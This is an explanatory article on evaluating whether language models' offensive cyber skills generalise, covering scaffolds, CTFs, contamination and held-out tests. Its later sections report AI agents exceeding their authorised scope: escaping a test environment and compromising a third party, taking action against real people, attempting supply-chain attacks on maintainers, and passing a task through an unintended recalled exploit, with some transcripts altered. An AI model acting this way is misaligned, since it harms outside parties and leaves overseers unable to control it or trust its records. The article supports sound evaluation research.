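# Measuring whether language models generalise offensive cyber skills beyond the tasks they were trained on

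## What it means for a cyber skill to carry over

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, steal data or take control. Large language models have acquired a good deal of this skill, and researchers, AI developers and government institutes have been trying to measure how much since about 2023. They have a limited number of test tasks, and a model that solves them may have a skill that works elsewhere, or it may be able to solve only those tasks and others much like them. *Transfer*, also called generalisation, is success on tasks that differ in a stated way from those the model trained on. To measure it, evaluators need to know both what the model trained on and what the test contains, but they often know only the test well.

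### How a model works on a security task

A language model alone only reads and writes text. To let it act, engineers put it inside a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model tools (usually a command line and a text editor), keeps a record of what has happened so far, and runs a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model signals that it is finished or runs out of *tokens*, the word fragments developers use to measure how much text a model reads and writes. A model together with its scaffold is called an *agent*.

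Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold that they used at the AI developer Anthropic. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off software environment with no internet access, and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might break, and ran the program to check each guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a bug and demonstrated it. The team first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug, then started a separate run on each promising file. A final copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. People chose each of these steps, and different choices could have changed the results even with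 the same model.

### Exercises, ranges and real vulnerabilities

A *capture-the-flag challenge*, or CTF, is a security exercise in which the player attacks a deliberately flawed program or system to recover a secret string, called the flag. CTFs appealed to evaluators early on because grading requires only comparing two strings. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces interactive CTF evaluation to InterCode-CTF, a 2023 collection of 100 exercises, of which GPT-4 solved 40.

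The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) but became dissatisfied with them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their limitations. Most use only Linux. Their machines sit on a flat network, where each can reach all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few false leads and rarely include a defender who might notice the intruder. Players also publish solutions online, called "write-ups", which can end up in a model's training data.

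A *cyber range* is a simulated network for safely running multi-step attacks. Its designers can separate the machines with firewalls, mix operating systems, scatter clues across the network and install monitoring. The attacker's goal may be to achieve an effect, such as copying data out, rather than to find a string. Some ranges contain a *planted path*, a route to the goal that the designers deliberately built in.

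Evaluators also use flaws in real software. An *N-day* is a flaw that is already public, while a *zero-day* is one that the software's maintainers do not know about. N-days remain dangerous partly because owners install fixes late. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can also use the fix to find where the flaw was. The distinction matters for measurement because a public flaw may have entered the training data, along with its fix and other people's commentary.

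### Where the skill comes from

Models pick up security skills at several stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which includes program code, security manuals and CTF write-ups. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 486 records of successful solutions from a collection of 658 CTF-style challenges. They report gains of up to 9.9 percentage points across three other CTF benchmarks.

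In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. *Antares* (2026) trains agents to locate vulnerabilities in code, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage compares several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, scoring 1 each, and the other six fail, scoring 0, the average score is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards what it did in each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from what it did in each failure with a weight of 0.25, before any rescaling.

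That arithmetic doesn't distinguish a sound method from a lucky shortcut. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the same worry about fine-tuning on solution records. A script confirms that each record ends in the right flag, but nobody checks how the flag was obtained before the record is used for training. The model therefore also learns any tricks in the records that work only in exercises of that design.

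Models are trained differently, and outsiders rarely know how. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for its hacking abilities, which they attribute to general improvement in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reported. The same score on a test would therefore mean different things for these two models.

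### Transfer relates a training set to a test set

A claim that a model generalises is incomplete unless it states what the model was trained on and what it was tested on. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) specify both in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*. They created versions of one simulated company network with the same layout, flaws and goal, changing only the numerical addresses of the machines. Agents trained on five versions and were then tested on a sixth.

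One agent, trained by reinforcement learning, won every game in all five training versions and none in the sixth. When the addresses changed, it represented the same situation as if it were an unrelated one. A second agent, which combined a prompted language model with a small classifier trained on records of earlier play, won 52.2% of games on a familiar version and 51.6% on the new one. Its skill was mediocre but carried over almost completely. Evaluators therefore need both the success rate on the new tasks and the drop from the old ones.

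The highest success rate on the sixth version, 95.1%, came from a language model that was given a prompt and had never trained on the game. This result shows that the model's earlier training was enough for this network, but it does not measure how well learning from five versions carries over to a sixth.

Changing addresses is about the smallest change possible. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, makes a distinction that helps sort larger changes. It separates a *capability*, the type of action or goal, from a *domain*, the environment in which someone applies it. Reconnaissance is one capability, but studying a company from outside takes quite different work from exploring its network from within.

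A cyber skill can carry over to an environment the model did not see in training, where the attack itself is familiar. The flaw and the method of exploiting it stay the same, but details such as the addresses, application or operating system change. Failure here suggests that the model's method relied on details of the training tasks.

A model trained on one *attack class* may or may not be able to carry out attacks from a related class. An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same kind of flaw or serve the same stage of an intrusion. A model's skill can vary between classes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model averaged 100% on single challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, but 52% on those in evasion, which means avoiding detection. These figures don't account for what the model was trained on, so they cannot show how far training in one class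 helped with another.

For an agent that can solve exercises, the clearest example of a new type of task is running a whole intrusion, in which it must also decide where to look, what to ignore and what to do next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested this. Agents did well on a single vulnerable machine, but when the testers placed a vulnerable service among harmless ones, many agents scanned inefficiently or got stuck investigating the wrong service, even where they could exploit the same flaw in isolation. None completed the longest attack chain. Success on the separate parts of an attack therefore did not predict success on a whole one, though newer models have since completed long attacks on simulated networks.

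### New in date, old in kind

A model cannot have memorised a challenge that appeared after its training data ended. Recent challenges are therefore useful for testing, because *contamination* (test tasks, their solutions or close copies in the training data) can badly inflate a score, but a recent date does not guarantee that a task is unfamiliar to the model.

Suppose a competition publishes a challenge in December, four months after a model's training data end. The program, story and flag are all new, but the solution follows the same four steps as 200 older write-ups. Evaluators would say the challenge belongs to an old *task family*, a set of versions that differ on the surface but share the same underlying solution. Solving it shows that the model can cope with an unseen environment, but gives no evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. So a task is a proper *held-out task* only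 if the training data contain neither the task itself nor a near-copy of it.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of challenge matters a great deal. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial models on ten challenges, each on its own virtual machine, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The best model completed 35% of the steps on average. The models did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required nonstandard discovery. Ten challenges are few and stronger models have appeared since, so this pattern across challenge types deserves more weight than the 35% figure. Unfamiliar kinds of challenge also become familiar over time. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) observes that challenge designs that are hard for models become easier for them as write-ups enter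 training data.

Carlini and colleagues tested models on zero-days because a model that reproduces a known vulnerability may simply remember it, whereas it cannot remember a flaw that no one had found. This is a sound defence against recall, but a previously unknown flaw can still belong to a familiar class. Their most striking example, a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, depended partly on an integer overflow, a type of error that programmers have documented for decades. The team found it in the course of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Finding it in such heavily audited code is strong evidence that a model can apply familiar attack classes in new places, but it doesn't show whether a model can devise a new class of attack.

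### Writing a claim that a test can settle

To make a claim about transfer testable, a researcher has to specify the model and its scaffold, what the model was trained on, what changes in the test, what stays fixed, the budget, and what counts as success.

Xiao and colleagues come close to a complete example. They gave six named models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model had a command line, a text editor and no internet access. For each patch, it had three trials to make the unpatched software crash, then three more to turn a crash into a working exploit, with three million tokens per trial. An exploit counted only if it read a randomly generated secret from a file it could not normally access, and if it did so on the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of the 18. The main weakness is how little is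 known about the models' training, which is usual with commercial models. For a companion test on 21 Windows flaws, the team reported that every flaw postdated every model's training data. This rules out memory of those flaws but does not show how many similar ones the models had studied.

The scaffold belongs in the claim because it affects which tasks a model solves as well as how many. In tests on the *CyberGym* (2025) benchmark, four scaffolds reached similar success rates, but the tasks they solved overlapped little. The token budget can also determine whether a model succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one AISI range used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of three million would very probably have turned a success into a failure. Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean drawing out a model's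 best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training.

Now take the claim "the model can hack". Suppose that a developer has fine-tuned a model on 300 exercises, each a web application with an SQL injection flaw, a common weakness in websites. The vague claim becomes three:

1. *Unseen environment.* With a command line, no internet access and two million tokens per attempt, the model recovers the flag in at least 60 of 100 attempts on 20 applications absent from its training, written in other programming languages, each with an SQL injection flaw.
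2. *Related attack class.* With the same tools and budget, on the applications from training, the model recovers the flag in at least 60 of 100 attempts after the developer has replaced the SQL injection flaw with a command injection flaw.
3. *New type of task.* With the same tools and 50 million tokens per attempt, starting outside the network with no password, the model takes administrator control of a simulated network of 15 machines, which it can enter through an SQL injection flaw, in at least 5 of 10 attempts.

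Each claim also needs a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning. If that model already managed 60 of 100, the new training contributed nothing that could carry over. One claim can also hold while another fails, since a model might pass on unseen applications but fail on command injection. Failure on the network would be hard to interpret because the length of the task, the starting point, the budget and the goal all changed together. Ondřej and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research on cyber agents for changing several things at once, which is why they changed only the addresses.

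A claim about whether a model can attack *hardened targets* should list the targets' protections, because the term is imprecise. A hardened target is a system running with the security protections that a careful owner would enable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised a simulated network with stronger security controls in every completed run, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These findings need not conflict. Help Net Security reported that AISI's network ran without one group of Windows protections and with no staff responding to alarms, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges limited agreement on what counts as security best practice.

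### What depends on the answer

Developers and governments have to act on a small sample of tests, often quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. One of OpenAI's conditions for that level concerns zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Nobody can run a test on many such systems, so anyone judging whether a model meets the condition has to infer from the tested systems to others. OpenAI had earlier applied the safeguards for the next level down to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level.

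Governments also have to infer real-world capability from test results. After AISI's results on its Zero Energy range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes the centre's Peter Haigh warning that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. If evaluators overestimate transfer, developers withhold tools that defenders could have used, and if evaluators underestimate it, developers release a dangerous model with weak protections. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing such decisions on several evaluations, since a single one is unlikely to be conclusive.

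### What a model can do, tends to do and is free to do

Transfer, as defined above, concerns *capability*, which is what a model can do when someone directs it to the task and gives it proper tools. *Tendency* is what the model does of its own accord, such as whether it stays within its instructions. *Safeguards* limit what users can obtain from the released product. A test that mixes these up will give inaccurate results for all three.

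Safeguards can hide a model's cyber capability from testers. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated monitors to divert high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has less cyber skill. An outsider testing the public product might therefore mistake refusals for inability, or score GPT-5.2 without knowing it. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the safeguards off and warned that the results do not describe the models in public use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test models before and after adding safeguards, and again as close to release as possible.

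A model's tendency to act outside its assigned task needs to be tested separately from its skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. OpenAI reports 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope in an AISI evaluation that began in July 2026, two of them involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol. Such events show that an agent attempted something nobody had assigned, but they do not measure how often it would succeed at an assigned attack.

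Capability and tendency also do not have to rise together. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The article contrasts this with independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. Good behaviour, like skill, may not carry over from one setting to another. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

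## Checking for tasks the model has seen, and testing on newer ones

A solved task is evidence of transfer only if the model had not already seen it, and many public test tasks have been online for years. Evaluators try to find out whether a model has seen a task, but they often can't, so they also look for tasks it could not have seen.

### How test tasks reach the training data

The write-ups that players post after competitions often include the flag, and researchers also publish old challenges as benchmarks. NYU CTF Bench, for example, collects challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that a Python package for using this benchmark gives access to every flag in it.

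*CyberGym* takes its 1,507 tasks from real vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs. The fixes are public, and each task description is a reworded version of the fix's commit message. A model trained on public code could therefore have seen both the fix and the message without seeing CyberGym.

Developers also build practice environments from old competitions. Zhuo and colleagues' training collection is one example, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* notes that a program generated it from public material. If an evaluator's benchmark draws on the same competitions, a model may have already practised on the benchmark's tasks.

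These routes need different remedies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by what information reaches the model and which precautions fail to stop it. The table lists its five types, with examples from security.

| What reaches the model | Example | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself, in any wording | The training data contain a write-up of the challenge | Keeping the task private |
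| The material behind the task | An evaluator writes a private task from a published vulnerability report | Using unpublished sources, or tasks that combine several |
| A later outcome | The task asks which component will turn out to be flawed, and the training data contain the answer | Using questions still open at the model's cutoff |
| A familiar pattern | The challenge is new, but hundreds of write-ups describe the same solution | Altering the task and checking whether the score holds |
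| The answer, during the test | The agent finds the solution online or in a leftover file | Isolating the agent and reading its transcripts |

Their central claim is that keeping a test private addresses only the problem in the first row. The second row is a particular problem in security, where evaluators often rely on public documentation to confirm that a flaw is real.

### What an outsider can check

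Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test tasks. The usual method is to look for long runs of words that appear in both, which catches copies but misses paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level on a test because it had been trained on reworded test questions that a text-matching filter would have missed.

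Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's training data, so they can only prompt the model and check whether it completes a task's text or produces its flag. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the task. A failure shows little, because a model can benefit from training text it can't recite. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry on their disclosure form. They also had two people review 41 documents that report test results, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The reviewers agreed poorly on several questions, so this finding gives only a rough picture of the field.

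A model can also have knowledge about a challenge without being able to solve it. CTFKnow, a 2025 set of 3,992 technical questions based on CTF challenges, tests that knowledge separately. Lee and colleagues conclude from this and related work that models have a great deal of security knowledge but are poor at applying it. A good score on such questions therefore doesn't show that a model solved a particular challenge from memory.

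Transcripts give more direct evidence that a model has seen a task. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a pattern called "soliloquizing", which researchers noticed while working on EnIGMA, a scaffold for CTFs. The model writes its thoughts, commands and their supposed results in a single response, without running anything, and sometimes ends with a correct flag. Since the model never interacted with the target, the flag probably came from its training data.

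*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* gives an idea of how common outright recall is. It examined 1,056 flags that six models recovered on four established benchmarks. In 127 cases, the flag appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in any output from the target. Human reviewers checked all 127 and judged that the model had worked out the flag in 115 cases and remembered it in nine. Of the other three flags, one had leaked from the test setup, one was a guess, and one remained unclear.

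Nine flags in 1,056 is under 1%, but this is a minimum because transcripts, though good for catching memorised answers, are poor for catching memorised methods. A model may remember the method from a write-up, carry it out properly on the target, and read the flag from the output. The transcript then records a real attack and may not show that the model had already read the solution.

### Solutions found during the test

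An agent with web access can find a solution it never saw in training. Lee and colleagues measured this by adding web search to D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one model plans and others carry out the steps. Across three models and 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, the total number of solves rose from 68 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%).

The logs contained 71 cases in which an agent looked up an existing solution. In 63 it copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the Python package mentioned above and printed the flag. There were enough look-ups to explain all 62 extra solves, although some may have failed and several may have been for the same challenge. The instructions required the agent to begin with a web search, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would look for solutions unprompted.

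Cutting off internet access removes most of this problem but also weakens the agent. Human players look up techniques during competitions, and a real attacker would too. Isolation also doesn't remove solutions left inside the test environment, such as a fix in a project's version history, and it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised a third party's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that some transcripts from that incident had been altered, so evaluators of very capable models need to monitor the test environment's boundary from outside as well as read the agent's transcripts.

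### Splitting tasks by the model's cutoff

A *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data supposedly include little or no new information. An evaluator dates each task by when its flaw or solution became public, then sorts the tasks into those from before and after the developer's stated cutoff. The model attempts both groups with the same scaffold and budget. If it solves a much smaller share of the later tasks, exposure to the earlier ones in training may have helped it solve them.

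*CyberGym* compared models' performance on real vulnerabilities from before and after their cutoffs. For each task, the agent received a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. Adding 139 recent vulnerabilities to the benchmark made the comparison possible. It covered the four models that had more than 50 tasks after their cutoffs.

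| Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups were equally easy for the model. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real difference. All of these values are well above that, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. The researchers concluded that contamination had limited impact.

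That is a fair reading, but the newer groups are small and the solve rates are low. GPT-4.1 solved eight of the 142 newer tasks, and would have solved about 14 at its earlier rate. With groups of this size, the standard test of two proportions would have given a p-value below 0.05 only if GPT-4.1 had solved six or fewer. The test could therefore detect a fall of more than half in the solve rate, but could easily miss a fall of a third. The counts for GPT-4.1 are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of about seven percentage points.

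A harder version of the task gives a little more support to the researchers' conclusion. When GPT-4.1 received the code without any description of the flaw, it reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities in the whole benchmark and 3.5% of the newer ones (five of 142). Five successes are very few, but if the model had memorised many of the older flaws, that should have helped it most in this version.

Splitting existing tasks by date takes little work, but the split stops being useful once a model's cutoff is later than the newest task. CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, so every CyberGym task predates it. The same has happened to other benchmarks whose designers chose recent material. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* notes that Cybench used competitions from 2022 to 2024, and CVE-Bench used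 vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024.

A model can have seen the fix for a flaw disclosed after its training cutoff, because a programmer may repair the flaw in public code weeks before anyone announces it. The older and newer flaws may also differ in more than age. *PentestEval* (2025) groups vulnerabilities that became public after the cutoff with flaws that nobody had disclosed or that have no entry in the public CVE catalogue. If a model does worse on that group, it could be because the flaws in it are of a different kind.

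### Writing private tasks

Evaluators can also write their own tasks and keep them secret. They design or find a flaw, confirm that someone can exploit it, build an automatic check for success, and test the model in an environment that nothing can leak from. This works for models with any training cutoff, as long as the tasks stay secret.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes two test sets built on unpublished material. One of them, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how programs function without their source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs. Many of the tasks use the same program, compiled or protected differently, so they amount to far fewer than 262 independent tests. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier model.

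Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges involving software like that in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, which nobody had published, so the results are stronger evidence against recall than even a private set of challenges built on well-documented vulnerabilities could provide.

This kind of evidence also takes a lot of work to produce, partly because the same zero-days can't be used indefinitely. OpenAI is rightly reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers publish fixes, later models can train on them, so the evaluator needs new flaws. Tasks invented from scratch last longer but take expert time to write, and their flaws may be tidier than real ones.

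Keeping tasks private also makes results hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether the tasks are fair or unusually easy for one company's models. An outside evaluator testing a commercial model normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them. Even a task that nobody has seen can have a solution much like ones the model saw in training.

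### Entering live competitions

A live competition supplies new challenges that other people wrote and that have no write-ups yet. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to let several agents enter one without disrupting it. Each agent downloads the challenges and submits its flags through a shared relay. The relay presents all the agents as one team, so human players see one extra team on the scoreboard instead of six. It passes only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers, and it keeps the agents' progress separate so that one agent's success doesn't help another.

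The team entered five competitions in July and August 2025 with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and had three attempts at each challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. The team then compared the results with those of the same six model-scaffold combinations on NYU CTF Bench. A challenge counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

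| Model, average of both scaffolds | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| All | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All three models did more than twice as well on the old challenges, from NYU CTF Bench, as on the new ones. Their training cutoffs, from April 2024 to early 2025, all came after the old competitions, so the models could have trained on the write-ups. Scores on the old benchmark may therefore exaggerate the models' skill, though the three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

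The gap could be due to contamination, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions and bases their weights on team results and votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the older ones. The researchers consider the two groups broadly comparable, but the higher average suggests that the live events were harder, and a competition's overall weight is a poor guide to the difficulty of its individual challenges.

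SekaiCTF, which had a weight of 55, was particularly hard for the agents, and only one of the six combinations earned a place in the ranking. But SekaiCTF can't explain the whole gap. The reported percentages imply 176 live challenges, 37 of them from SekaiCTF. Even if every recorded solve came from the other four events, the solve rate across those four would be about 8%, still far below 14.4%.

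The researchers also tried to reduce recall directly. They ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini on the old benchmark again, telling them not to use prior knowledge of the challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from an average of 13.6% to 9.7%. With the same scaffold, D-CIPHER, the two models averaged 5.4% in the live competitions. If these figures are taken at face value, the instruction removed almost half of the gap between the old benchmark and the live competitions.

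The fall probably isn't a reliable measure of contamination. The instruction forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", so a model that obeyed it might also have stopped using ordinary security knowledge. A model also can't reliably ignore what it has learned, so recall may have continued. Lee and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of contamination, but they call their overall evidence suggestive and say they could not separate contamination from difficulty.

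A live event can't be rerun, so two models are directly comparable only if both entered it at the time, and the researchers could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins. Next year's model will face different challenges written by different people, so a higher score might only mean that the competition was easier. The small budget also matters, because 45% of failed attempts on NYU CTF Bench ended when the agent reached its spending limit.

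### Why the two studies disagree

CyberGym's results suggest that exposure hardly mattered, while CTFusion's suggest that it mattered a lot. Some of this difference probably reflects real differences between the tasks. A CTF write-up may contain a complete solution and a flag that works unchanged, so remembering it can be enough to solve the task. A CyberGym agent has to construct an input that crashes a particular program, and a public report or fix seldom explains how to do that. CyberGym also gives every agent a description of the flaw, which reduces the advantage of having read about it before.

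The designs also have different weaknesses. CyberGym compared older and newer flaws from the same source, prepared in the same way, so differences in difficulty were less likely to distort the result, but it had few newer tasks. Lee and colleagues had more live challenges and found a larger gap, but they compared competitions written by different authors.

GPT-4.1 was tested in both studies, and its two results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. Its solve rate was 58% lower on the live competitions than on the old benchmark, and 42% lower on CyberGym's newer flaws than on the older ones. It solved eight of the newer CyberGym tasks, and would have solved seven if its rate had halved. The evidence against a large effect comes from the other models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 11 of 88 newer tasks when a halved rate would have given about five.

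Contamination may explain part of the twofold gap between old and live CTF challenges, but these results don't show how much. On CyberGym, contamination seems unlikely to have doubled the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, but the counts for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini make a doubling harder to rule out. Neither result necessarily applies to newer models, which may have trained on more security material and may also depend on it less.

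### Separating difficulty from exposure

An older reference model can help separate the two explanations if its training cutoff falls before both sets of tasks existed. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the old set and 55% of the new one, while the reference model solves 50% and 40%.

The reference model can't have seen either set, so its fall of 10 points suggests that the new tasks are harder. The new model fell by 25 points, and exposure to the old set may explain the extra 15. If so, the new model would have scored 65% on the old set if it had never seen those tasks.

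The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The stated cutoffs are right, and neither model could look up solutions during the test.
- The new model had seen nothing of the new set.
- Both models had suitable scaffolds and the same budget on both sets.
- The new tasks don't depend on recent software that only the newer model knows about. If they do, the reference model falls further than difficulty alone would explain, and the estimate of exposure comes out too low.
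- The extra difficulty costs both models the same number of points.

The last assumption is convenient but arbitrary. The reference model's score fell by a fifth, from 50% to 40%. If greater difficulty reduces every model's score by the same *proportion*, the new model's 55% corresponds to about 69% on the old set, and exposure explains 11 points instead of 15. We can't tell from the four scores which assumption is right.

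Chance matters even more. With 100 tasks in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the 95% margin around the 15 points is about 19 points either way, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that exposure had no effect. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the margin would be about six points, and the result would be fairly convincing.

A suitable reference model is also hard to find. One for NYU CTF Bench would need a training cutoff before 2017, and no model that old could attempt the tasks. The method works best for material from the last year or two, because a slightly older model has not seen it but is still competent.

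### OpenAI's set of newer vulnerabilities

In September 2026, OpenAI faced this problem when assessing how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. One of its tests was *ExploitBench* (2026), which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

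OpenAI's system card acknowledges that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, which was also present in the old version of V8 used in the test, and exploited that one to take control of the program. The attack worked, but Astra passed the task by recalling a flaw that the task was not meant to test.

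OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public from June to August 2026. The first disclosures came at least a month after Astra's stated cutoff of 30 April, so Astra is unlikely to have read about the flaws, although a fix could have appeared in public code earlier. Newer versions of Chrome should also have fixed flaws from 2023 and 2024, so recalling an old one would no longer be enough.

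The system card shows the results on the new set in a chart, but its text says only that Astra did much better than Sol, without giving figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. A footnote adds that a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

The two scores measure different things, so the fall from 100% to 39% can't be attributed to contamination. The public test gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit and takes the best of five attempts. The new test counts only attacks that run the attacker's own code, and its targets include official releases of Chrome. It also seems to average over attempts, since 39% of 20 vulnerabilities is not a whole number. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions, so even a perfect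 model might score below 100%.

Using Sol as the reference model doesn't solve the problem. Sol's score fell by at least 67 points and Astra's by 61, so the subtraction used above would give exposure a negative effect. That would be an odd result, because Astra visibly relied on an old vulnerability in this test. The comparison is unreliable because the scores are on different scales, the public test's maximum score may have understated Astra's ability, and Sol had probably seen many of the older flaws too.

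The new set is still useful without that comparison. Astra exploited recent flaws at more than three times Sol's better rate, on material that was probably new to it. It also used two zero-days that OpenAI had not planted and that no training data could have described. The set covers only one program, V8, and has only 20 vulnerabilities, so each accounts for five percentage points of the score. The result is good evidence that Astra's skill extends to new flaws in V8, a program security researchers have written about extensively.

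## Changing one thing about a task the model can solve

A new task usually differs from an old one in several ways at once, so a lower score on it is hard to explain. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem by taking a task the model already solves, changing one feature that shouldn't affect the solution, and checking whether the model still solves it.

Suppose a model recovers a flag by finding the password check in a small program and working out the password. The evaluator renames every variable and runs a reference solution to confirm that the flag can still be recovered. The evaluator then gives the model the renamed program with the same tools and budget. If the model fails, it was probably relying on the names.

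The evaluator also has to rerun the original task. Models vary from run to run, so if the evaluator chose tasks because a model solved them once, some of those successes will have been luck. If the model solves a task half the time, it will fail the renamed version half the time even if the new names make no difference. The evaluator needs several runs of each version to tell a real drop from bad luck.

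### What an evaluator can change

| Feature | Example of a change | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Calling a variable something other than "password" | The model used names as clues instead of following what the code does |
| Irrelevant code | Adding loops that never run | The model has trouble finding the part that matters |
| Layout | Adding spaces or reordering a function's inputs | The model recognises a sequence of text |
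| Addresses | Renumbering the machines on a network | The model learned steps tied to particular machines |
| Tools | Replacing one network scanner with another | The model learned a recipe of commands |

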